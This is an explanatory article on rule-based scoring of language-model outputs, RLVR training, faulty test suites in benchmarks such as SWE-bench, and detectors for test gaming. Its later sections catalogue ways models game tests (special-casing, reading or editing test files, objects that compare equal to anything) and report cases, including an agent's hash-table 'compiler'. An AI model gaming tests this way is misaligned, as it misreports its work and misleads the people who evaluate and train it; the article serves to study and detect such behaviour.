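# Rule-based scoring of model outputs, with penalties for test gaming and compute cost

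## What a rule-based score is made of

A rule-based score is a number that a program assigns to a language model's output by applying fixed rules. Depending on the task, the program runs tests on code the model wrote, matches a short answer against a stored one, or compares the verdict of a debate with a known correct answer. Developers use these scores to compare models and to train them. In both cases, the score is a proxy for whether the model did what the task required, which is harder to measure. The two can differ even on a very small task.

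Suppose the task asks for a Python function, `is_prime(n)`, that returns True when n is a prime number and False otherwise. It comes with six tests: the function should return True for 2, 7 and 13, and False for 1, 9 and 15. One reply is a working function that tries every divisor up to the square root of n:

```python
def is_prime(n):
    if n < 2:
        return False
    d = 2
    while d * d <= n:
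        if n % d == 0:
            return False
        d += 1
    return True
```

Another reply lists the primes that occur in the tests:

```python
def is_prime(n):
    return n in (2, 7, 13)
```

A third reply contains no code, only the sentence "I don't know how to do this reliably."

A plain pass/fail program runs the six tests and gives 1 if all of them pass and 0 otherwise. The working function gets 1, and so does the list of tested primes, although the list returns False for 3, 5, 11 and every other prime it leaves out. The reply that declines gets 0, so it ranks below the list, which would mislead anyone who used it.

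### The record behind the score

Here, a grader is a program that turns a model output into a score. Anthropic's guide *Demystifying evals for AI agents* uses the word more broadly, for any logic that scores some aspect of performance, including a second language model or a person. A single 0 or 1 discards most of what a grader can record. For each output, it can record four things: whether the output is correct, whether a check flagged it for gaming, whether the model abstained, and what resources the model used.

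Test gaming means passing the tests by means that do not solve the stated task. It is a form of what the literature calls reward hacking, where a measured score goes up and the real objective suffers or stands still. The list of tested primes is an example of special-casing, in which the code recognises particular test inputs and returns the expected outputs. An abstention is a reply that declines to answer. With these entries the replies no longer look alike:

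| Output | Plain pass/fail score | Correct | Flagged for gaming | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Working function | 1 | yes | no | no |
| List of tested primes | 1 | no | yes | no |
| "I don't know" | 0 | no | no | yes |

The resource entry records quantities such as running time or the number of tokens, the word fragments that a model reads and writes. In a sample configuration for a coding agent, Anthropic logs token counts and response times alongside the graders, but these measurements don't affect the pass/fail verdict. Separate entries let a developer decide after the run how much an abstention or a thousand extra tokens should count, which wouldn't be possible if only pass/fail results had been recorded.

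To fill in the "correct" entry, the grader needs more than the six visible tests, which the model can read or run while it works. It also needs held-out tests, also called hidden tests, which check the same task but which the model never sees. Their effectiveness depends on the inputs they use. The special-cased function gets 165 of the 168 primes below 1,000 wrong, so one held-out input drawn at random from 1 to 1,000 has only about a one in six chance of exposing it. Ten such inputs have about a five in six chance, and a test author who deliberately picks 11 exposes it with a single input. For a question with a short answer, the grader uses a reference answer instead of tests. Anthropic also recommends a reference solution for each task, a known working output that passes all the graders, because it proves that the task is solvable and that the graders are set up correctly.

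A false pass is a wrong output that the grader accepts, and a false fail is a correct output that it rejects. False passes can happen without gaming. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (Zhang, 2026) studies wrong programs that read as honest attempts and pass because the tests check too little. False fails often result from formatting. *From Accuracy to Robustness* (Huang, Zeng et al., 2025) gives the example of an answer of "180 minutes" where the reference is "3 hours", and reports that rules for grading mathematics rejected about 14% of correct answers but almost never accepted a wrong one. Some cases are hard to classify. Anthropic reports that Claude Opus 4.5 failed a flight-booking task as written because it found a loophole in the airline's policy that gave the customer a better result than the expected solution. Whether that is a false fail depends on what the task's author wanted.

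The "flagged" entry comes from a gaming detector, which sometimes flags legitimate work (a false alarm) or overlooks gamed work (a missed case). For example, a detector that searches the code for the tested inputs catches `n in (2, 7, 13)`, but it also flags a legitimate function that, for speed, looks up small primes in a table before trying any division. It misses `n*n in (4, 49, 169)`, which is the same cheat written differently.

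Such disguises occur in practice. In *LLMs Gaming Verifiers*, Helff, Delfosse and colleagues (2026) gave models puzzles that required finding the rule that sends some trains east and others west, for instance that trains with a red car go east. Some models just listed the eastbound trains, and a grader that only checked each train's label accepted the list. In one case GPT-5 wrote the list in the syntax of a rule, so it looked like a general hypothesis but named individual cars.

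### Comparing models and training them

When developers compare models, they give each model the same tasks and average the grader's verdicts. This doesn't change the models, so grader errors affect only the reported results. If the errors affect every model about equally, the ranking stays the same. But Huang and colleagues found that rule-based graders rejected a larger share of correct answers from stronger models, which would make those models look worse than they are.

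Reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards (RLVR) feeds the score back into the model. Pan, Liang and Lin (2026), in *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning*, write the reward for an output y to a prompt x as

$$v(x,y) = \begin{cases} \alpha & \text{if correct} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

In practice, "correct" can only mean that the grader accepted the output. In one common algorithm, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), the training program samples a group of replies to the same prompt, grades each reply i with a reward $r_i$, and computes its advantage $A_i = (r_i - \mu)/\sigma$, where $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of the group's rewards. It then adjusts the model to make replies with a positive advantage more likely and the others less likely.

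Suppose a group of eight replies to the prime task contains two working functions, one list of the tested primes, four functions with bugs and one "I don't know". A grader with only the visible tests gives 1 to the working functions and the list, and 0 to the rest, so the mean is 0.375 and the standard deviation about 0.48. The three passing replies each get an advantage of +1.29, and the other five each get −0.77. The update therefore reinforces special-casing as strongly as a real solution, and discourages an honest "I don't know" as strongly as broken code. The adjusted model then produces the next group of replies, and the process repeats thousands of times.

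Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, worked out when this loop goes wrong, assuming a grader that never rejects a correct output. Let p be the probability that the grader accepts an output, and q the share of accepted outputs that are wrong. The model is then correct with probability p(1 − q), but the training reward depends on p alone. If p rises from 0.5 to 0.8 while q rises from 0.1 to 0.5, the reward increases by 30 points and correctness falls from 45% to 40%. They also find a feedback effect, in which wrong outputs contribute more to the next update as their share of accepted outputs grows. They prove that even a complete log of the training run can't be used to tell whether some accepted outputs are wrong, because the grader returns the same rewards in either case. Detecting these errors requires outside information about correctness, such as from held-out tests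 or human audits.

How much these errors harm real training runs is less settled, and seems to depend a good deal on whether they repeat. Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, trained an 8-billion-parameter model on short Python problems and inverted all the test results for randomly chosen groups of replies. With up to 20% of groups inverted, the final score stayed within one percentage point of the clean run, although the 95% interval at 20% ran from a loss of 2.9 points to a gain of 1.8. Random inversions partly cancel out, and on average they multiply the advantages by 1 − 2p (p here is the inversion rate) without changing their direction. A thin test suite behaves differently because it accepts the same wrong program every time.

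Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, tested the effect of repeating errors by building faults into an otherwise exact arithmetic grader. When the grader rejected correct answers in a certain format, two small models learned more slowly but reached about the same final accuracy. Training went worse when the grader accepted any output containing a chosen word. When the word was "Certainly", the models opened their replies with it and still did mostly sound arithmetic, but their accuracy levelled off below what they reached with the exact grader. When the word was "python", they wrote Python-like code followed by an arbitrary number, and true accuracy fell to nearly zero. The grader's error rate at the start of training did not predict which of these outcomes would occur.

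In two other experiments with less artificial graders, score and quality also diverged. Helff and colleagues trained two identical models on the train puzzles, one with the grader that accepts lists and one with a grader that first renamed all the trains and cars, so that a list of names no longer matched anything. Only the model trained with the lenient grader developed a gap between its lenient and strict scores, and the gap kept widening. Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues (2026), in *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked*, trained a 4-billion-parameter model to explain why an access policy had allowed or blocked a request. Their lenient grader checked whether the cited reasons were enough to settle the decision and ignored superfluous ones. The score from that grader ended at 0.940, while an exact measure of quality dropped from 0.731 to 0.667, as the model began citing eight features when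 three settled the decision. Training on the exact measure instead raised that measure to 0.871.

Zhang's experiment had a better outcome than these, and it used a test suite that people actually train on. One set of runs rewarded a 1.5-billion-parameter model for passing a Python benchmark's original tests, about three per task, and the other used roughly a hundred generated tests per task. The original tests inflated the training score by 8.37 points. Yet after 400 steps the two versions of the model differed by only 0.20 points on held-out tasks, and wrong programs had not become more common among the accepted ones. The weak tests therefore distorted the score far more than they affected the model. One plausible reason is that each of these wrong programs fits a single task. In the experiments that went badly, one trick (a magic word, a padded list of reasons) earned reward on every task,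 so the model could learn it as a general strategy. Zhang makes no claim about larger models or longer runs.

### Rules, model judges and human review

Rules are cheap to run, always give the same verdict on the same output, and give reasons that anyone can inspect, but they work only for tasks where someone can write down a check. A model judge, a language model that grades or flags outputs, can handle essays or customer conversations, but it costs more per output, its verdict may change between runs, and it needs calibration against people. Expert human review is the standard for that calibration, but it is slow and expensive, so Anthropic's developer documentation recommends many automatically graded questions with a slightly weaker signal over a few graded by hand. For training, Pan and colleagues, in their survey, rate the risk of reward hacking as medium for learned reward models and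 low for rules. Huang and colleagues found that some judges they had fine-tuned were more accurate on a fixed set of answers but easier to fool once another model trained against them. The survey's rating for rules looks too low, because its literature search ended in April 2025, before the experiments with trains and access policies, and in both of those the lenient grader was a fixed rule.

### From answer matching to RLVR

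The simplest rule is exact matching, which gives credit only when the output equals the reference answer. It suits tasks with clear-cut categories, such as Anthropic's example of labelling tweets by sentiment. Programmers wrote unit tests for their own code long before language models existed, and benchmark designers later adopted them to check generated programs. MBPP, the Python benchmark used in experiments by Zhang and by Plesner and colleagues, dates from 2021.

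Lambert and colleagues later named training on such checks reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) in *Tulu 3* (2024). In reinforcement learning from human feedback, a separate reward model learns to predict which answers people prefer, and its predictions serve as the reward. Lambert and colleagues kept that training objective but replaced the reward model with a function that verifies the answer. They applied the method to mathematics problems and to instructions that a program can check, and described it as a simpler form of existing work, including reinforcement learning from the results of running code. *Efficient Reasoning via Reward Model* (2025) also traces the idea to DeepSeekMath, the 2024 paper that introduced GRPO. DeepSeek-R1, a 2025 reasoning model, then made the method popular. According to Pan and colleagues, it was rewarded for giving a correct final answer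 in the required format and for placing its reasoning between set markers.

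## Scoring code by running tests

A grader for code extracts the program from the model's reply, runs it, compares the output with the tests' expected results, and combines the comparisons into a score. Each step can cause a correct program to fail or a wrong one to pass.

### From reply to verdict

Replies usually mix code with explanation, so the grader first extracts the code, for instance by taking the last block between code markers. If it takes the wrong block, or if a length limit cut the reply off halfway through a function, the resulting failure looks the same as a bug. On tasks from real software projects, the model changes files in an existing code base, and the grader applies the changes as a patch, a list of lines to add and remove. Rajan (2026), in *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments*, reports that one of the study's own scripts dropped the parts of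 a patch that did not apply and tested the rest without raising an error. A grader should stop with an error whenever a patch doesn't apply in full.

The extracted code is untrusted and may delete files, open network connections or never finish. The grader therefore runs it in an isolated environment, usually a container with its own files and no network access, and limits its time and memory. Each output gets a fresh container so that nothing one program leaves behind can affect the next. These settings affect scores. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) lists the operating system and the Python version among the causes of spurious failures in SWE-bench, a 2023 benchmark built from bug reports and feature requests in 12 open-source Python projects. For this reason, *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*, from the Center for AI Safety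 (CAIS), documents the hardware and resource settings it used.

The time limit also determines whether slow code counts as correct. Ye, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Themis*, count it as a grader error when a correct but inefficient program passes, since efficiency is part of the task in programming contests. Zhang, who studied MBPP's short Python exercises, did not count programs as wrong if they failed only because they ran out of time on very large inputs. Either convention is defensible if the task statement specifies which one applies.

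If the task asks for a function, the grader calls it with each test's inputs and compares the returned value with the expected one. If it asks for a complete program, the grader feeds it text and compares what it prints with the expected output. Strict equality often rejects correct answers. In Python, 0.1 + 0.2 differs from 0.3 in the seventeenth decimal place, and two correct programs may list the same items in a different order. The test author must decide how much rounding error to allow and whether order or trailing spaces matter. The comparison should also run where the tested program can't interfere with it, because some programs pass by ending the test run early.

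### All tests or a share of them

Code is usually scored by the all-or-nothing rule from the prime example. SWE-bench applies this rule to two groups of tests per task, both hidden from the model. The first group fails on the old code and should pass after the fix. The second passes on the old code and should still pass after the fix.

The alternative is to score the share of tests passed. In the prime task from the previous section, a function that always returns False passes three of the six visible tests, so it would get 0.5. If the tests covered every number from 1 to 1,000, it would get 0.83, because 832 of those numbers are not prime. A useless program can thus get a high score, and the score depends on the author's mix of tests.

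For training, rewarding the share of tests passed has an advantage over rewarding only replies that pass every test. GRPO learns from a task only if the replies in a group receive different rewards. If none of eight replies passes every test, the all-or-nothing rule gives them all 0 and the model learns nothing from that group. The share of tests passed can still rank them, and the ranking is sometimes sensible. For example, a prime checker that tests `d * d < n` instead of `d * d <= n` wrongly accepts 9, but it passes five of six tests and ranks above `return False`. However, `return False` also ranks above an otherwise correct function with a missing colon, which gets 0 because it fails to run.

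Under the all-or-nothing rule, one wrong test is enough to fail a correct program. If each test independently has a 1% chance of being wrong, a suite of three tests has a 97% chance of having no errors, but a suite of 100 has only a 37% chance. Longer suites catch more wrong programs, but they also reject more correct ones unless someone checks the tests.

### Scoring several attempts with pass@k

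A model gives different replies to the same prompt, so evaluators often sample several. The measure pass@k is the probability that at least one of k replies passes. To estimate it for a task, the evaluator draws n replies (at least k), counts the number c that pass, and computes

$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - \binom{n-c}{k} \Big/ \binom{n}{k}.$$

The fraction is the number of ways to pick k failing replies divided by the number of ways to pick any k replies. A benchmark's pass@k is the average over its tasks, and pass@1 is the average share of replies that pass.

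Of the eight replies to the prime task described earlier, three pass the visible tests (two working functions and the list of tested primes), so pass@1 is 3/8, or 0.375. For k = 4, there are 70 ways to pick four replies, and 5 of them contain no passing reply, so pass@4 is 1 − 5/70, or 0.93. If held-out tests reject the list, c drops to 2, pass@1 to 0.25 and pass@4 to 0.79.

False passes inflate pass@k more as k grows. If a model never solves a task but one of its eight replies is a false pass, pass@1 is 0.125, pass@4 is 0.5, and pass@8 is 1, so the task counts as fully solved. Developers who resample until the tests pass face the same problem. Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), whose work Zhang cites, found that false passes limit how well this method can work, however much compute is used.

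### How suites go wrong

A weak suite causes false passes because no test exercises the part of the program that is wrong. *What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026; a different Zhang from the author of the MBPP study) gives the example of a patch for pandas, a Python library for data tables. The patch passed every test although it ignored one of the function's options.

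False fails often come from tests written for one particular fix. In a task from pylint, a program that checks Python code, the tests import a function called `get_annotation`. The original programmer introduced that function, but the task description never mentions it, so a valid fix that uses a different name fails before any test runs. OpenAI calls such tests narrow. It calls tests wide when they check things the description did not ask for. In a task from the mathematics library SymPy, the original change fixed three problems and the tests cover all three, but the description covers only one.

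Other tests are wrong. MBPP+ extends MBPP with many automatically generated tests, whose expected answers come from running a reference solution. Zhang found a bug in the reference solution for a task about runs of capital letters, so 48 of that task's 102 extra tests have wrong expected answers. For the input "Aaa", the expected answer is 0, but the correct answer is 1.

### What the 2026 audits counted

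Several audits in 2026 measured how common these faults are. Their percentages are easy to misread because they refer to different sets of tasks, and some count false passes while others mostly count false fails.

Rajan looked for false passes in SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 SWE-bench tasks that software engineers had screened for faults. Claude Sonnet 4 wrote deliberately wrong patches for 49 of these tasks, and a task counted as hackable if at least one patch passed. The first version of the paper, from June 2026, reported rates of 28.5% (14 of 49 tasks) for SWE-bench Verified and 25% (4 of 16) for R2E-Gym, a collection of training tasks. Both figures still circulate, but Rajan has since revised the first to 22.4% (11 of 49) because the only patches that passed on three of the 14 tasks contained the correct fix. The R2E-Gym patches no longer exist, so the second figure relies on the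 attacking model's descriptions of what each patch would do.

Even the revised rate depends heavily on how a wrong patch is defined. It falls to 16.3% if only patches that a human reader labelled as hacks count, and to 8.2% if the wrong behaviour has to appear on an input that the bug report mentions. A stronger attacker raises the rate. When Claude Sonnet 5.5 saw 30 lines of the reference fix, it wrote patches that passed the tests but behaved differently from that fix on 28 of the 49 tasks in a single run. Without those lines, its rate was 32.0%. All 49 tasks come from only two of the 12 projects, so none of these rates describes the whole benchmark.

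Hackability measures whether tests would accept wrong solutions if a model tried to exploit them, but models may rarely try. Rajan found wrong solutions that pass the tests for 9 of the 112 tasks in DeepSWE 1.1, a newer coding benchmark. Yet a strict review of 1,344 passing patches from five leading models confirmed only 12 as wrong, which puts the lower bound at 0.9%. TestJack, a separate effort that used different models and a different definition of wrong, rejected 43.5% of passing DeepSWE runs.

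OpenAI mainly found false fails. Its February audit covered the 138 of 500 Verified tasks that its model o3 did not solve consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and they found serious faults in the tests or description of 59.4%. That is about 82 tasks, so at least 16% of the full benchmark is faulty. The rate among the other 362 tasks is probably lower, because OpenAI picked tasks that models fail, and tests that reject correct fixes make models fail. *Patch correctness in automated program repair* (2026) also warns that such a sample can show how an evaluation goes wrong but can't give a rate for the whole benchmark.

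OpenAI had recommended switching to SWE-bench Pro, which has longer and more realistic tasks, but withdrew the recommendation after auditing that benchmark too. In OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, an automated filter flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks, which then went through two reviews. Investigator agents supervised by a researcher judged 200 tasks broken (27.4% of the 731), and engineers judged 249 broken (34.1%). OpenAI's overall estimate is about 30%. A broken task may reject correct solutions or accept incorrect ones, and for 9.4% of the benchmark the engineers' most common complaint was that the tests check too little. The best model passed 80.3% of the tasks, so it must have passed some of the broken ones.

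Zhang and colleagues audited SWE-Gym, a collection of training tasks, for tests that reject correct fixes. Two language models rated every test condition, and an agent then wrote an alternative fix that followed the task description. A task counted as faulty only if its tests rejected such a fix when the program ran. By this standard, 55% of 2,001 tasks were faulty. In the sample they later used for training, the share was 74% among tasks that a 9-billion-parameter model never solved in eight attempts, and 20% among those it sometimes solved.

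A model still judges whether a given fix is reasonable, and two human checkers both agreed with its judgement in only 33 of 45 cases. Repairing the task descriptions gave better evidence. When the researchers added the missing requirement, the number of passing attempts rose by an average of 2.1 out of eight, and in one task it rose from zero to seven. The number did not rise for tasks they left unchanged.

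| Audit | Tasks examined | What the figure counts | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rajan, revised | 49 SWE-bench Verified tasks from two projects | tasks where a wrong patch passes | 22.4% |
| OpenAI, Verified | 138 of 500 tasks, those o3 did not solve consistently | faulty tests or description | 59.4% |
| OpenAI, Pro | all 731 public tasks screened, 286 reviewed | broken tasks, either direction | 27.4% (agents), 34.1% (engineers) |
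| Zhang and colleagues | 2,001 SWE-Gym training tasks | tasks where a correct fix fails | 55% |

### Training on weak and strong tests

These percentages don't measure how training on faulty tests affects a model. Zhang tested this for false passes in July 2026, in the MBPP experiment from the previous section. The experiment was preregistered, meaning that Zhang committed to the main analyses before the data existed.

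Zhang trained the main model, Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B-Instruct, with GRPO on 250 MBPP tasks for 400 steps, using five random seeds in each of two arms. In one arm, the reward was based on the original tests, which averaged 3.1 per task. In the other, the extra MBPP+ tests replaced the originals and averaged 105.4 per task. Everything else was identical. Zhang then scored both arms with extra tests on 128 MBPP tasks that neither had trained on, and on 164 tasks from HumanEval+, another Python benchmark.

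Although the training score was inflated by 8.37 points, the strong-test arm led by only 0.20 points on held-out tasks (90% interval −0.42 to +0.74). Before the experiment, Zhang set a limit of 1.5 points for calling the weak tests harmless on average, and the interval's upper bound was well below it. Both arms improved on the untrained model by 2.3 to 2.9 points on held-out MBPP tasks. If anything, the comparison favours the strong-test arm, because it trained on the same kind of tests as the held-out ones.

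Zhang also examined all 2,821 rewarded programs in the weak-test arm that failed the extra tests. Real bugs accounted for 47.57% (95% interval 36.4 to 60.5), so counting every failure as a bug would have roughly doubled the bug count. The other programs failed because an extra test was wrong, an input broke the task's own rules, the description allowed another reading, or the program ran out of time. The share of real bugs was 68.84% under Zhang's first set of rules and fell as the review found more faults in the tests.

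A small audit before training predicted which tasks would produce false passes. Zhang drew 16 solutions per task from the untrained model and computed each task's leakiness, which is, of the solutions that passed the original tests, the share that failed the extra ones. Across tasks, leakiness had a rank correlation of 0.80 with the share of false passes among rewarded programs during training (1 would mean the same ordering of tasks), and 0.79 after adjusting for difficulty. On tasks the audit had flagged as leaky, 45.9% of rewarded programs were false passes, compared with 2.1% on the others.

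This fits Zhang's explanation of why the harm was so small. On 9 of the 11 tasks with the most persistent false passes, the same wrong outputs made up at least as large a share of the untrained models' false passes as of the trained models'. Training rewarded these errors, but it gave correct programs in the same group the same reward. The share of false passes stayed close to 15% throughout.

The tracking result and the large share of real bugs also appeared in two other models, deepseek-coder-1.3b-instruct and Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, where 45.37% and 62.78% of the false passes were real bugs. Runs of 800 steps with these two models showed no growth in false passes either, although a moderate rise could easily have gone undetected in the Llama runs. The one hint of local damage was that the weak-test arm of the Qwen model ended 1.60 points behind on 47 held-out tasks with leaky original tests.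 The difference was reversed in the DeepSeek model, so this may be chance.

The experiment used models of 1 to 1.5 billion parameters, 400 steps in the main runs, and exercises that take a few lines of Python. With five seeds, it could not reliably detect a true gap of 0.2 to 1.5 points. A larger model might produce false passes that a small one never does, and longer programs leave more room for them.

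Zhang and colleagues provide some larger-scale evidence. They trained a 9-billion-parameter model on sets of 512 SWE-Gym tasks, matched for difficulty, with three seeds. Replacing tasks that reject correct fixes with sound ones raised the model's score by 2.4 points on SWE-bench Verified and 2.7 points on SWE-bench Pro. When they also added tests to catch false passes, the training reward on those tasks fell by 13 points, but held-out scores did not change detectably. This resembles the MBPP result, but the added tests caught only a quarter of the known false passes, so a more thorough suite might still have helped.

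Ye and colleagues did see a benefit from generating new tests for contest problems, about 4,000 of which had come with five tests or fewer. They report improvements of 3 to 5% on three benchmarks for models of about 7 billion parameters. Thin tests may be more harmful on contest problems than on MBPP because contest problems have many special cases and efficiency requirements. On current evidence, false fails in training data are worth fixing first on repository tasks, and the value of removing false passes depends on the task.

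### Choosing and strengthening a suite

When tests are used to report a score, false passes matter whatever their effect on training, because they inflate the score directly. Rajan reports that SWE-ABS, a strengthened set of tests for SWE-bench Verified, rejects 19.71% of the patches that passed the original tests. A developer with limited time can run the leakiness audit first and begin with the worst tasks. In the MBPP experiment, fixing the test suites of 18 of the 250 training tasks would have removed about half of the false passes.

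That audit needs a stronger suite to compare against. Without one, a developer can make small changes to a correct program, such as replacing `<=` with `<`, and measure the share of these altered versions (mutants) that the tests catch, called the mutation score. *CodeAssay* (2026) prefers it to code coverage, the share of lines that the tests run, because coverage is only weakly related to how well a suite finds faults. For its 185 tasks, the full suites caught 3,311 of 4,008 mutants, a score of 82.6%, and the hidden tests alone caught 74.8%. Some mutants behave like the original program, so a suite usually can't score 100%.

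Ye and colleagues write new tests at scale by having a language model write two programs for each problem. One generates inputs, including extreme cases, and the other rejects inputs that break the problem's stated limits. They get the expected outputs by running a known correct solution. Because running every test on every training output takes a lot of compute, they keep a smaller set that still catches a collection of deliberately faulty solutions.

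Every new test should pass on the reference solution and fail on the wrong program it is meant to catch, and the developer has to run it on both to check. When Rajan had a language model write repair tests, 65 of the 105 that gave a clear result failed on the reference fix. A model judge that only read the tests reported 7 of 8 hackable tasks as repaired, but running the tests confirmed only one.

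A test that the reference solution passes can still be faulty, because it may require details that only the reference contains. *Patch correctness in automated program repair* reports that the developers of SWE-ABS inspected all 500 tasks and found such tests among their additions in 53. They revised or removed these tests before the main evaluation. A developer can look for this fault by running each new test on several correct solutions written independently of the reference. If a test checks a legitimate requirement that the task description omits, the simplest fix is often to add the requirement to the description.

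Tasks that no model solves deserve this check before anyone drops them as too hard or keeps them as a sign of difficulty. In *SWE-Bench Pro V2*, Dan, Da and colleagues (2026) checked the 731 public tasks of SWE-bench Pro this way. One agent compared each description with its tests and reference patch, and the team then ran four agent configurations on every task and examined the failures. They repaired some tasks and discarded others, which left 642. Rajan later used Claude Sonnet 5.5 to try to get wrong patches past the tests on 100 of the remaining tasks, and still succeeded on 23.

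## Detecting code that games the tests

Even a repaired test suite passes some wrong programs, and a pass/fail verdict doesn't show whether a model made an honest mistake or wrote the program to fit the tests. A gaming detector tries to tell the two apart, and its result goes into the "flagged" entry of the grader's record. Some detectors run the program on new inputs, some inspect the files or the source code, and some give the model tasks that it can pass only by gaming the tests.

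### How programs game tests

The prime task, with its visible tests for 1, 2, 7, 9, 13 and 15, can illustrate the main classes:

| Class | What the program or model does in the prime task |
|---|---|
| Special-casing | returns True for 2, 7 and 13, and False for everything else |
| Reading the test file | opens the file of visible tests, finds n and returns the stored answer |
| Changing the tests | edits the expected answers, or makes the test script always report success |
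| Altering the comparison | returns an object that Python treats as equal to anything |
| Heuristic for the tested range | checks only whether 2 or 3 divides n, which gives correct answers up to 24 |

*Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026) describes a plain case of special-casing. A small model had to compute a sum from a list of numbers. Its program returned 6 for one of the two lists in the visible tests, 14 for the other, and 0 for any other list. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) describes a variant that counts calls. A test expected two different database names for the same input, so Claude Sonnet 3.7 wrote code that gave a different name on the second call. In the same experiments, GPT-5 altered a comparison by wrapping an error code in an object that counts as equal to any string.

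Heuristics are harder to classify. In *EvilGenie*, Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld (2026) describe a program that tried every possibility for small inputs and returned 0 for large ones. They call such programs misaligned behaviour but not reward hacking, because the program may have been the best the model could produce for a problem it couldn't solve. This choice greatly affects how accurate a detector appears to be.

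### Held-out tests and the gap

The most common detector compares a program's results on visible and held-out tests. If $s_{\text{visible}}$ and $s_{\text{held-out}}$ are the shares of each that the program passes, the gap is

$$\Delta = s_{\text{visible}} - s_{\text{held-out}}.$$

The size of a gap depends on the held-out tests as well as on the program. The list of tested primes passes all six visible tests and gives the right answer for 83.5% of the numbers from 1 to 1,000, so its gap on those numbers is 16.5 points. If the held-out tests contained only primes above 13, its gap would be 100 points. The heuristic that checks divisibility by 2 and 3 has no gap if every held-out number is below 25.

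*SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) uses the gap to compare coding agents, which are language models that edit files and run programs in a loop. Each of its 30 tasks is to build a complete system. The smallest is a parser for the JSON data format, with about 1,500 lines of code in the reference solution, and the largest is an operating system kernel, with about 110,000. The visible tests check one feature at a time, and the held-out tests combine the same features. For a database, separate visible tests check joining two tables and grouping rows, while a held-out query may do both. The task description requires these combinations, and the reference solution passes both suites.

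The agents' scores on the visible tests were nearly all close to the maximum, so differences between agents showed up only on the held-out tests. The gap between visible and held-out scores grew with the size of the reference solution. Its 90th percentile, the level that one run in ten exceeds, rose by about 27 points for every tenfold increase in lines of code. The largest gap was 21 points on tasks under 10,000 lines and 100 points on tasks over 25,000. But code size is a rough predictor (R² = 0.21), since some small tasks combine features in difficult ways. Weaker models, as ranked by a general knowledge test called MMLU, had larger gaps because they scored about as high as stronger models on the visible tests but much lower on the held-out tests.

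One of the largest gaps between visible and held-out scores came from obvious gaming. When asked for a C compiler, OpenAI's Codex agent ran the visible test programs through an existing compiler and stored the results in a 2,900-line table. Its "compiler" computed a hash (a short fingerprint) of the input and looked up the stored output. It passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the held-out ones. Earlier in the same run, Codex had written a real compiler of 7,900 lines that passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the held-out ones. The search procedure around the agent selected programs by visible score, so it replaced the real compiler with the table.

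Such exploits were rare, however. Far more often, an agent had written each feature separately and the features did not work together. One database passed every visible test but only 35% of the held-out ones, because the code for grouping rows couldn't find columns that the code for joining tables had added. Zhao and colleagues say this is not deliberate gaming, but they call the whole difference between visible and held-out pass rates a "reward hacking gap".

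Khalifa and colleagues object to this reading because ordinary bugs and incomplete solutions also pass visible tests and fail hidden ones. In one of their examples, a program had to add up how long a series of attacks leaves an enemy poisoned. It handled overlapping attacks incorrectly, but none of the visible tests contained an overlap. Nothing in the code referred to the tests, so they classed the error as an ordinary bug. EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* reports the same difficulty with about 750 coding problems, for which the researchers built deliberately exploitable graders and a secure one. Many of the differences between the exploitable and secure graders' scores came from programs with ordinary bugs that the tests were too limited to catch.

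Another SpecBench result supports the objection. Zhao and colleagues also tested a C compiler that Claude Opus 4.6 had written under human supervision, using a different test suite during development. The compiler passed 97.8% of SpecBench's visible tests and 83.3% of the held-out ones, a gap of 14.5 points. Nearly all of the gap came from invalid programs that the compiler should have rejected, such as one that passes three arguments to a function that takes two. Test gaming can't explain the gap, because nobody had developed the compiler against SpecBench's visible tests. Zhao and colleagues attribute it to the suite used during development, which contained no invalid programs.

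They also tried adding tests of combined features to the visible suite. The gap fell from 35 to 9 points on a database task, but it rose by 25 points on the C compiler and hardly changed on several other tasks. If agents had neglected combinations only because no visible test covered them, the gap should have shrunk on every task, so the results suggest that the agents often couldn't make the features work together. A gap is best read as a measure of how far the visible score overstates the program's quality, and finding out whether gaming caused it requires looking at the code.

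### How many flagged programs are gamed

Gabor and colleagues looked at the code agents wrote when given 154 hard problems from LiveCodeBench, a collection of programming contest problems. For each problem, the agent got a folder with the description, a solution template, a file of visible tests and the script that runs them. It had ten minutes and could edit any of these files. The researchers held back 30% of each problem's tests, up to ten. A person then reviewed the runs that a held-out test, a file check or any of five model judges had flagged.

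On nine of the problems, the tests themselves were faulty. For the other 145, the percentages that Gabor and colleagues give for Claude Sonnet 4, a 2025 model, correspond to these numbers of runs:

| Type of program | Passed all tests | Passed only the visible tests | Failed visible tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | 61 | 2 | 49 |
| Hardcoded (special-casing) | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Heuristic | 3 | 3 | 24 |

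A detector that flags any program passing all visible tests but failing at least one held-out test would flag the six runs in the middle column. Its precision, the share of flagged runs that are gamed, is 4/6 (67%) if heuristics count as gaming and 1/6 (17%) if only hardcoding does. It misses 27 of the 30 heuristics. It also misses two of the three hardcoded programs, because in those two the model had special-cased only some of the visible tests and failed others.

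These percentages are rough because so few runs were flagged. There were nine in total, including those of Codex with GPT-5 and Gemini CLI with Gemini 2.5 Pro. Four were honest, two hardcoded and three heuristic. The honest programs were too slow or missed an edge case, and each failed only one held-out test. A detector that required two failures would have cleared all four, but it would also miss more gaming, because agents often combine a real algorithm with special cases, and such programs pass many held-out tests.

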